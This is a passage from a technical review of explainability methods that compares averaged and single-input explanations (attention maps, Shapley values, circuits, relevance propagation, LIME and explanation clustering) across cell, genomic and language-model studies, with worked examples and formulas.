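Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, point out that attention doesn't depend on which output one wants to explain. They instead used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that You and colleagues tested on BERT, to explain cell-type predictions one cell at a time. Genes with high relevance matched established markers better than the most expressed genes did. Among subtypes of blood cells, the match was closer for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The models' attention maps did not show this difference.

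Marker genes shared by two similar subtypes had almost no relevance on their own but became relevant in combination with other genes. A network of pairwise links cannot represent this dependence, just as the process graphs could not represent that two activities matter only together.

They also trained a model on simulated data from a network of 128 genes whose links they knew. The relevance of a suppressed gene identified its direct targets slightly better than chance, but did not show whether those targets went up or down. When the researchers revealed only some of the links, as would be realistic, no method matched the true network significantly better than randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. As with variance, a ranking can favour the right genes, and so look regulatory, without identifying what controls them.

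### FNDC5: one gene, several maps

*Central Dogma Transformer* (Ota, 2026) applied attention to links between genes and stretches of DNA. The model predicts how much a gene's expression changes when experimenters silence an enhancer, a piece of DNA that can raise the expression of a distant gene. Its input is about 114,000 DNA bases around the enhancer, divided into 896 segments, and fixed vectors for genes and proteins. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects.

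The strongest effect in the validation data involved FNDC5, a gene about 726,000 bases from its enhancer. Attention from genes to DNA peaked 47,400 bases to one side of the enhancer, while the gradient peaked 56,700 bases to the other. Across 100 examples, the 20 segments with the most attention and the 20 with the largest gradients shared an average of only 2.2 segments. Two random sets would share about 0.4, so the methods are weakly related.

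Ota favours the site highlighted by the gradient, where the protein CTCF binds and helps fold DNA into loops. Separate data show that the enhancer and FNDC5 touch in the folded genome. However, the attention peak also lies at an annotated CTCF site, and the contact data are about the enhancer and the gene rather than either site. Masking each site in the model's input would show which one the prediction depends on.

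The attention maps also varied by head. In the layers where DNA segments attend to each other, some heads focused on a few positions and others spread their weight over the whole window. The gradient consistently highlighted one site, partly because it combines the effects of all heads.

Attention from genes to DNA had the opposite problem. The maps for different genes were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99, and each was so flat that Ota had to sharpen it before a peak was visible. The sharpening turns a 10 percent difference between two weights into a 37 percent difference. Averaging these maps over genes would lose almost nothing, but only because the map for FNDC5 has so little information specific to that gene.

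Ota gives two reasons. The gene vectors are the same in every example, and the DNA window is centred on the enhancer, so it does not directly represent where the genes start. The first reason explains why a gene's map hardly changes between examples, but not why different genes have the same map.

*Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) used each cell's measured expression as input for the next version of the model. Attention then concentrated on known regulatory sites. Across 28 genes, the 10% of segments that received the most attention contained 7.7 times as many CTCF sites as expected by chance. This is less surprising because the DNA vectors come from a model already trained on data about such sites. The concentration also depended on the choice of genes. With 9,335 genes instead of 2,361, attention became nearly uniform.

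In this version, gradients disagreed with a direct intervention. The genes with the largest gradients tended to be those that changed most in the experiments, with a correlation of 0.82. When Ota instead set a gene's expression to zero and recorded the predicted changes, the correlation with the experiments was about 0.07. Ota argues that zero expression is too far from anything in the training data for the model to handle. Ota may be right, but the 0.82 correlation is between two scores for single genes, and a gene with highly variable expression could rank high on both. Kendiukhov's standard would require that correlation to exceed the one obtained by ranking genes by variance before it counted as evidence of regulation.

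## Language models: averaged and single-input explanations tested by intervention

Interventions like the masking test suggested for FNDC5 take little compute in small language models, and several groups have used them to compare averaged explanations with explanations of single inputs. Two of the main studies score internal features, attention heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons rather than attention maps, so their figures don't measure how faithful attention is. But averaging affects these scores in ways that also apply to attention weights, and the same tests would work on both.

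### Replacing every map with the average map

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested attention summaries by substituting them for the model's own attention maps. They averaged each head's attention weights, position by position, over a task's training texts, and used this average in place of the head's map for every input. To measure how much this hurt performance, they froze the model and trained a small classifier on its vectors, with and without the replacement.

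Across six versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, replacing every map lowered scores on six tasks by an average of 8 percent. Replacing half of the maps usually made little difference. These are some of the results for the smaller RoBERTa, where 1 is the best possible score:

| Task | Attention removed | Average maps | Own maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a text | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
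| Judging sentiment | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Judging grammar | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Attention adds 0.35 to the score for finding names, and the average maps alone provide 0.32 of that. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention adds 0.12, and the average maps provide only 0.03 of it. How much the average maps leave out therefore depends on the task, even for the same model.

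The averages work as well as they do because many heads attend by position. In about 90 percent of the average maps, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40 percent of heads put most of their weight on the special tokens, as Clark and colleagues had found in BERT. For such heads, the map for a single input adds little to the average. However, the classifier learned from the altered vectors, so it may have compensated for some of the loss in performance. Stronger models also lost more performance than weaker ones.

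Two more recent papers build on this result. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures average attention in trained language models and uses it to predict how their internal vectors change on average. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) fixes the weights of selected heads partway through training, using patterns estimated from a sample of inputs.

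### Features in film reviews

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared averaged and single-sentence scores with the effects of an intervention. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They scored the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than attention weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as praise. The list here had 32,768 features, most of them inactive (zero) in any given sentence.

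The researchers trained two classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used only 116 of the features. They computed a Shapley value for each feature, which estimates how much it raised or lowered the classifier's output. The local explanation is the set of values for one sentence, and the global explanation is each feature's mean value over 2,000 sentences, with signs kept.

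They set one feature at a time to zero inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. In each of 100 sentences, they tested the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest averaged scores. They measured importance by the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect, and direction by the same correlation with the signs included.

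| Measure | Features | Linear, local | Linear, averaged | Network, local | Network, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | All tested | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Importance | Active in the sentence | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Direction | All tested | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Direction | Active in the sentence | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

### Averages rank features that are absent

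In the first row, the local scores had the higher correlation in all 100 sentences, so they seem far better at identifying important features. But the average gives high ranks to many features that are inactive in a particular sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

Suppose a sentence activates features P and Q, and removing them has effects of 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. Features R and S are inactive, so removing them has no effect. The averaged scores for P, Q, R and S are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and the local scores are 0.3, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01. The averaged scores put P and Q in the right order, but their rank correlation with the effects across all four features is −0.74. The local scores put P and Q in the wrong order, but their rank correlation is 0.74 because they are close to zero for R and S.

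Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the comparison using only active features. In the linear case, the local advantage disappeared, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. In the network, the averaged scores were clearly better. The researchers suggest that averaging preserves information about which features consistently matter. An average over 2,000 sentences is also less noisy than a score from one sentence.

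The share of tested features that were active explained only 2 to 8 percent of the variation in the local advantage between sentences. This does not rule out the confound, because if roughly the same share is inactive in every sentence, inactive features can lower the averaged result everywhere without explaining the differences between sentences. When the researchers controlled for how strongly each feature was active, the local scores still correlated with importance, at 0.184 and 0.150. The local scores therefore apparently contain a little information beyond which features are present.

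The same confound can affect attention. If a hospital summary ranks nitroglycerin first, it will look wrong for a patient who never received the drug, even if it ranks that patient's other treatments correctly. A fair comparison of the two explanations would remove treatments the patient never received from the summary before ranking the rest.

### Why the averaged scores lose direction

The local advantage on direction remained when only active features counted. As with RETAIN's contributions, signed scores can cancel out when averaged, and in the linear case we can see exactly how. The score of feature $j$ in a sentence $x$, and its mean over the 2,000 sentences, are

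$$\phi_j(x)=w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j), \qquad \Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j).$$

Here $w_j$ is the classifier's weight for the feature, $x_j$ is its activation in the sentence, $\bar x_j$ is its mean activation over the 2,000 sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its mean activation over a separate comparison set of 100 sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same film reviews, so the difference between $\bar x_j$ and $\mu_j$ is mostly due to chance.

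The choice of 100 comparison sentences can reverse the sign of a feature's averaged score while hardly changing its local score. For a feature with a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.11, the averaged score is 0.02 if the feature's mean in the comparison set is 0.10, but −0.02 if that mean is 0.12. In a sentence where the activation is 1.1, the same two comparison means give local scores of 2.00 and 1.96.

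The negative correlations of the averaged scores may therefore be partly an artifact of that choice. The statistical test does not account for this, because all 100 test sentences share the same averaged scores and so the same wrong signs. The network's scores start from the same comparison set, so they probably have a similar problem.

A global explanation can still contain the direction of a feature's effect, even though averaging deviations from a mean removes it. The weights $w_j$ are also global, since each feature has one weight for the whole dataset. In another test, the researchers raised each of the 116 features slightly and averaged the effects over many sentences. The direction of these effects had a correlation of 0.410 with the weights and −0.054 with the averaged Shapley values.

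The direction correlations are weak even for single sentences, at 0.144 and 0.094. One reason may be that the Shapley values explain the two classifiers, while the intervention changes GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the features matter to the language model itself. Another reason may be that the scores come from the last token of each sentence, while the intervention changes the feature at every token.

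The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, local and averaged scores identified the changed features equally well, with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the only sentiment word, both were close to chance, at 0.520 and 0.509. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. If they scored the shortened sentence, the features the word had activated may also have been inactive and so had small local scores.

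### Do the same components matter for every input?

An average can describe single inputs well only if they are alike. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how alike inputs are in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10 percent, a set known as a circuit.

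They then made a summary for each task by counting. If $C_i$ is the circuit for input $i$, the summary $S$ contains every part that appears in at least half of the $n$ circuits. Its match with single inputs is

$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If three inputs have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, the summary contains only A, and reuse is 50 percent.

To test whether a summary was specific to its task, the researchers set all its parts to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on that task. They compared this drop with the average drop on the same task after removing the summaries of the other five tasks. The table has results for two ways of estimating contributions. EAP-IG uses gradients, and RelP uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

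| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own summary, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own summary, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

For heads and blocks, the summary closely matches the circuit for a typical input. But it also largely matches the circuits for other tasks, so it explains little about how the model does the task being studied. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG summaries shared 17 parts. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were heads, one of which was an attention sink. Similarly, in the cell models, ranking genes by variance worked well whichever gene the experimenters had suppressed.

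Neurons have the opposite problem, because inputs share few of them. In the model with the fewest neurons, 229,376, each input's circuit had about 23,000, and a reuse of 3.9 percent is about 900 of those. Removing the shared neurons still caused large losses on most tasks, so they included important ones. But someone who used them to explain a single answer would miss over 95 percent of the neurons the method had selected for that answer. Features from sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

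The summaries depended more on the method than on the task. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG and RelP summaries of the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG summaries of different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

### A faithful summary can combine two mechanisms

Removing parts of a model may not reveal that a summary has mixed different cases. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks, so that half of their examples were additions and half asked which object was in a particular box. They averaged the score of each connection between the model's parts over all examples, kept the 5 percent of connections with the highest averages and switched off the rest. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained, with 1 meaning all of it.

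The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit from addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit from boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was therefore faithful to both tasks, but it was not a single mechanism that both used. Of its connections, 28 percent were in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the box circuit. Like the Backward Explainer's graph, it combined parts from different cases without recording which parts belonged to which cases.

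The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did.

But different explanations do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models copy sequences of tokens and varied only how common the tokens were. The 75 circuits they extracted looked different for common and rare tokens, yet generally worked for both. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance in all but the smallest model. When a model has several routes to the same answer, the search method may keep one route for common tokens and another for rare ones.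 To find out whether two explanations reflect different mechanisms, one has to test each on the other's inputs, as both groups did.

Explanations can also look the same when the mechanisms differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced why attention heads in GPT-2 attend where they do when the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". One head helps by attending to information about the right name, here Mary. If the right name came second in the opening pair, the head relied on a signal marking the second item of a pair. If it came first, as Mary does, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. An attention map would show where the head attends but not which of these signals led it there. The descriptions of the signals come from another language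 model, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

Comparing groups of inputs can reveal where a model is likely to make mistakes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided additions into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. For each group, Sun estimated the importance of every connection in Gemma-2-2B, then compared the groups by rank correlation. Additions with a longer first number formed a different cluster from those with a longer second number. Although order doesn't affect a sum, the model was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A single explanation averaged over all additions would have hidden the difference between the clusters. Sun did not test whether making the two clusters' circuits more alike would improve accuracy.

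### Predicting how a model will generalise

The studies so far test whether explanations match what a model does now. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used attention patterns to predict what a model would do with inputs unlike its training data, then tested whether the model relied on those patterns.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, the valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, like "(())". The invalid strings had unequal numbers. A model could therefore classify all of them correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on new strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested because the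 third bracket has nothing to close. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings, but accuracy on the new ones varied widely.

To predict which rule a model follows, the researchers examined its attention from the answer position on ordinary strings. A position violates the nesting rule if the string up to that point has more closing than opening brackets. They called a head hierarchical if its attention weights separated the violating positions from the others in at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both.

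This summary counts how often individual maps have a particular property. Averaging the weights by position would probably have hidden the pattern, because violations occur at different positions in different strings.

None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the new strings by nesting. Of all the models that did so, 68 percent had a hierarchical head.

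The researchers then replaced every attention map in each model with equal weights. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, so the maps could explain very little about those classifications. On the new strings, the effect depended on the type of hierarchical head:

- Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the replacement.
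- Sign-matching heads gave more weight to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise favoured the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the replacement.

Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, but sign-matching heads apparently made the models worse at following it. All the new strings have equal numbers of brackets, so none ends on a violation. A sign-matching head therefore directs attention away from the brackets that prove the string invalid, which may be why the models did better without it. Replacing each map with the head's average map gave the same result as using equal weights.

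However, these results are for heads classified by what they do on the new strings, while the predictions were based on heads classified on ordinary strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads in the second group switched to favouring violations on the new strings. Removing the attention patterns of heads classified on ordinary strings tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. Many of the heads behind the successful predictions may therefore have supported the rule.

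Clearer evidence that an attention pattern can predict a model's behavior without the model relying on it comes from 79 larger models that turned statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" It will get this wrong if it has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead of the main one. The training data fit both rules. In 59 of the models, at least one head in the first three layers consistently attended to the main auxiliary on ordinary sentences. About 45 of these 59 usually moved the right verb in new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20, based on the reported precision and recall.

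Giving these heads equal weights lowered the average probability of the right verb by 0.7 percentage points, and giving them their average maps raised it by 0.2. Neither change was statistically significant. There is no evidence that the models needed these heads, though they may have had other heads that could take over.

A summary can therefore help predict what kind of rule a model has learned, even if it cannot explain a single prediction. It doesn't have to be easy to interpret, either. For the bracket models, Li and colleagues also trained a predictor on simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and where along the string the weight was centred. On models it had not seen, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the hierarchical heads.

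The number of layers and heads and one training setting, which can be known without looking inside the model, predicted the rule even better, with an AUROC of 0.95. But for models with a combination of depth and training setting that the predictor had not seen, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance. The attention statistics still reached 0.75 and the hierarchical heads 0.73.

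## Methods that group or weight individual explanations

A plain average counts every prediction equally and discards information about which predictions had similar explanations. Other methods keep more of that information by giving some explanations more weight, selecting a few, or sorting them into groups and summarising each group. Researchers built most of these methods for attributions such as Shapley values and have applied only a few to attention.

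### Signed sums, absolute sums and weights

Signed scores can cancel when averaged, as RETAIN's contributions do, so anyone who pools them has to decide whether to keep the signs. Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, write both options as one formula. They explained a transformer that predicts whether a radio link in a mobile network will fail the next day. For prediction $n$, each variable $c$ has a Shapley value $\phi_{n,c,t}$ on each day $t$, and the pooled scores are

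$$\psi_{n,c}=\sum_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{n,c,t}+\lambda\,|\phi_{n,c,t}|\right],\qquad \psi_c=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi_{n,c}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ keeps the signs, and $\lambda=1$ adds up absolute sizes.

Papry and colleagues kept the signs and pooled only the predictions that correctly warned of a failure. The link's seconds of downtime and bit errors made up about 86 percent of the total importance, while the weather variables scored close to zero. When they removed the weather data and retrained a smaller model, the F1 score rose from 0.90 to 0.94 in rural areas and from 0.69 to 0.83 in cities.

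The retrained model shows that a good predictor doesn't need the weather data, but the original model may still have used it. Weather could have raised the predicted risk before some failures and lowered it before others, which would also give a signed mean near zero. The summary also leaves out false alarms, so they didn't affect the ranking. In the cities, the original model's precision was 0.58, meaning about four in ten of its alarms were false.

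Signed and absolute sums of attention weights are identical because the weights are never negative. The choice between them matters once the weights are multiplied by gradients or values. Other choices matter for every kind of score. Suppose a model gives four customers probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.85 of cancelling a subscription. The table shows the scores for four of the model's many input events, with a dash where an event did not occur. The last column weights each prediction in proportion to how far its probability exceeds 0.5, so the fourth has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each.

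| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Mean when present | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Price change | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Complaint | – | 0.8 | – | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Support call | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

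Each of the four summaries puts a different event first. Late payment steadily pushes predictions towards cancellation. Price changes have the largest effects, but in both directions. The complaint has the largest single effect, on one customer. The support call matters mostly in the prediction the model is surest of. Weighting by confidence gives less weight to doubtful cases, which may be the ones people most want explained.

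### Averaging over influential training examples

Weights can also depend on which prediction one wants to explain. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, propose a method of this kind called AVA. For a new case it works as follows:

1. It estimates the influence $\rho_j$ of each training example, meaning how much the model's error on the new case would change if training gave that example slightly more weight.
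2. It keeps the $k$ most influential examples. The experiments used ten.
3. It computes an attribution $g^j$ for each of them, using either Shapley values or integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one.
4. It returns the weighted average $\sum_j \rho_j\, g^j / \sum_j \rho_j$.

This average excludes the attribution for the new case itself. If the influential patients all received a drug, that drug can appear in the explanation for a patient who never received it.

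To test AVA, Bhatt and colleagues trained a small decision tree on the same data and counted how many of the tree's features each explanation recovered. AVA did better than the attribution it was built on in 36 of 40 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three, although Bhatt and colleagues write that it always matched or beat it. In the largest loss, recall on a dataset of iris flowers fell from 95 to 85 percent. The test also favours averaging, because it compares every explanation with the same list of features. An average over ten examples will usually be closer to that list than a single explanation is, whether or not it describes the individual prediction better.

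### Counting how often a word decides a prediction

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, address the choice of denominator that affected the rare fraud alert. Their local explanations are anchors. A word is an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when a language model randomly replaces other words in the text. For each class, they count how often a word is an anchor ($A^+$) and how often it occurs without being one ($A^-$).

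Ranking words by $A^+$ favours common words, because even "the" is an anchor now and then by chance. Ranking by the share $A^+/(A^++A^-)$ favours rare ones, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets a perfect 1. Mor and colleagues instead assume that a fixed proportion of anchors is noise and estimate how likely each word is to be a genuine one. With the proportion they used, one half, the score before a final smoothing step is

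$$\tilde q(w)=2\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}.$$

In this invented example, a class has 1,000 anchors and 50,000 other words in total:

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not | Share | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 5,000 | 0.008 | −0.020 |
| broke | 30 | 50 | 0.375 | 0.059 |
| mouths | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.002 |

The count ranks "the" first, the share ranks "mouths" first, and the corrected score ranks "broke" first. Like the accumulated scores for process graphs, the corrected score subtracts evidence when an input occurs without deciding the prediction. The actual rankings for toy reviews classified as genuine followed the same pattern. The count's list included "it" and "the", the share's included "narrower" and "tipping", and the corrected score's included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste".

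Mor and colleagues then removed the top 20 words from the texts and measured how much the probability of the class fell. The share did worst. The plain count did about as well as the corrected score, so the case for the correction depends mainly on how useful the word lists look. The share was unlikely to do well on this test because it selects rare words, which most texts don't contain, so removing them usually changes nothing. A rare word may still matter greatly in a text that contains it.

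A second experiment gives better evidence that the corrected list describes the model. Adding "It is just a small item" to reviews that the model should classify as spam reduced accuracy by 60 percent, while the same sentence with "usual" in place of "small" reduced it by 8 percent. The summary had therefore identified a word that could change many individual predictions.

### Keeping a few explanations

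A list of words no longer contains any complete explanation. Another option is to keep some explanations whole and drop the rest. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by randomly altering the input many times and fitting a small linear model to the outputs. It also introduced submodular pick, which chooses a few LIME explanations for a person to read. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of input $j$ in explanation $i$, and let $I_j$ be an importance score that grows with the input's total weight over all explanations. The method looks for a set $V$ of fixed size that maximises

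$$c(V)=\sum_j I_j\;\mathbb 1\left[\,W_{ij}>0\text{ for some } i\in V\right].$$

Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method adds one explanation at a time, always the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. Suppose the offer has an importance of 2.0, the calls 1.5, elapsed time 1.0 and the role 0.4. The method first picks an explanation that uses the offer and the calls, which covers 3.5. It then picks one that uses elapsed time and the role, which adds 1.4, over one that uses the offer and elapsed time, which adds only 1.0 because the offer is already covered.

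*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes a test in which people had to tell a classifier trained on biased data from one trained on cleaned data. When the explanations they saw were chosen at random, 75 percent picked the better classifier, and more did when submodular pick chose the explanations. The survey also notes a drawback of submodular pick, which is that it needs a LIME explanation of every prediction before it can choose any.

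The formula counts an input as covered whether it raised or lowered the prediction, so the selected explanations may show only one of these effects. It also needs weights that can be zero. A softmax never gives an input exactly zero, so a single attention map would cover every input in its sequence. Using the method on attention would require a threshold below which a weight doesn't count.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, choose explanations by how well they predict. Each local explanation is a simple model $g_i$, which one can also apply to cases other than the one it was fitted to. The method compares its output for every case $x_j$ with the original model's output $\hat y_j$. The coverage of a set $S$ is the share of the $n$ cases for which at least one explanation in $S$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

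$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac1n\left|\left\{\,j:\min_{i\in S}\ell\left(g_i(x_j),\hat y_j\right)\le\varepsilon\right\}\right|.$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error. The method adds explanations one at a time to increase coverage, reduce the average error, or both. If the only goal is coverage, it is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage for a set of that size. The method then assigns each case the selected explanation that fits it best.

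In experiments on 12 datasets, sets of about five explanations often predicted the original model's output on new cases as well as the full set of 500 did. Seppäläinen and colleagues conclude that many local explanations are redundant. On artificial data with four groups, each following its own linear rule, the method recovered rules close to the true ones.

The method works less well on new cases, where it uses the explanation of the most similar training case. On the Adult income dataset, a single linear model for everyone matched the original model's outputs on new cases better than even the full set of local explanations did, although the local explanations were better on the training data. A poorly chosen local explanation can evidently match the model less well than a rough global one.

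*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) also maximises coverage, but requires every selected explanation to reach a minimum accuracy in its own region. On medical data with several classes, the selected explanations matched the original model 90 percent of the time and covered 40 to 50 percent of cases. Global explanations matched it 70 percent of the time and covered all cases. These figures don't show that the selected explanations are better on the cases they cover, because a global explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time on half of the cases and 50 percent on the other half also averages 70 percent.

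Neither method applies to attention maps, because a map such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives no prediction to check on another case.

### Grouping attention maps by what is already known

Grouping is the approach researchers have most often applied to attention. Its simplest form uses groups that exist before anyone looks at the maps. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) presents a model that detects a weakly pumping heart from its electrical signal. The paper contains separate mean attention maps by age, sex and whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Within each group, it also separates correct detections, missed cases and false alarms. The loan study would have needed the same split to reveal errors hidden in a class summary.

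The method cuts the signal at the heartbeats and stretches the segments to a common length, so that positions correspond across segments. But each map averages over four heads, three trained models and all the patients in its group, so it can still blend different patterns.

*Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (2023) groups attention by class because a single map may highlight patterns unrelated to its class, and pooling should reduce this noise. Pooling does weaken whatever varies randomly between maps, but a pattern that attracts attention in every class, such as an attention sink, remains in all the class summaries.

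The cell-state method for gene networks forms its groups from the model's internal vectors for the cells. One could also group predictions by their explanations, putting two predictions together if the same inputs seem to matter for both.

### Clustering the explanations themselves

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group individual explanations with a method called GAM. It takes the absolute values of the scores in each explanation, rescales them to sum to 1 and ranks the inputs. It then measures the distance between every pair of explanations and divides them into $K$ groups. GAM summarizes each group by its most central member, which is the explanation of a real prediction rather than a mixture like the average parcel map. It also reports how many predictions belong to each group.

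One of the two distances that Ibrahim and colleagues use is

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\sum_i \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i)\,\left(\pi(i)-\sigma(i)\right)^2,$$

where $\pi(i)$ and $\sigma(i)$ are the ranks of input $i$ in two explanations and $\pi_w(i)$ and $\sigma_w(i)$ are its weights. This formula would cause trouble with attention, which often concentrates on one input. The explanations (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are at a distance of $2\times0.24=0.48$. The explanations (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) disagree far more, but their distance is only $2\times0.0475=0.095$, because each product contains one small weight. Explanations with the same order have a distance of zero, even if one is (0.95, 0.05) and the other (0.51, 0.49).

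GAM did well on an artificial dataset in which only feature A was informative for half of the cases and only feature B for the rest. Using LIME, it divided 2,000 cases into groups of 953 and 1,047, with weights of 0.93 on A and 0.95 on B. With integrated gradients instead of LIME, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, so their sizes depended heavily on the attribution method. On a mushroom dataset, three groups shared about eight of their ten most important features, so grouping could add little.

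Grouping explanations is most useful when one class contains several patterns. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) simulates a class whose members belong to it for two different reasons. Clustering the Shapley values recovered both subgroups in all three types of classifier tested. Averages within each cluster then showed how different features led to similar predictions, whereas a summary of the whole class would have mixed the two subgroups.

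### How a local attribution can carry global influence

All these methods take the individual explanations as given. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that some popular local explanations are already partly global. Their main example is the Shapley value. For input $i$ among $p$ inputs, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

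where $D$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the values of this case and the others vary as they do in the data. An equivalent description is easier to use. Reveal the inputs one at a time in random order, and record how much the expected prediction changes when input $i$ is revealed. The average change over all orders is its Shapley value.

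Amoukou and Brunel apply this to a model that switches between two rules:

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0.\end{cases}$$

The inputs are independent with mean zero, and $X_6$ is equally likely to be above or below 0. When $x_6$ is below 0, the prediction is $x_1+x_2$, so changing $X_3$ has no effect on it.

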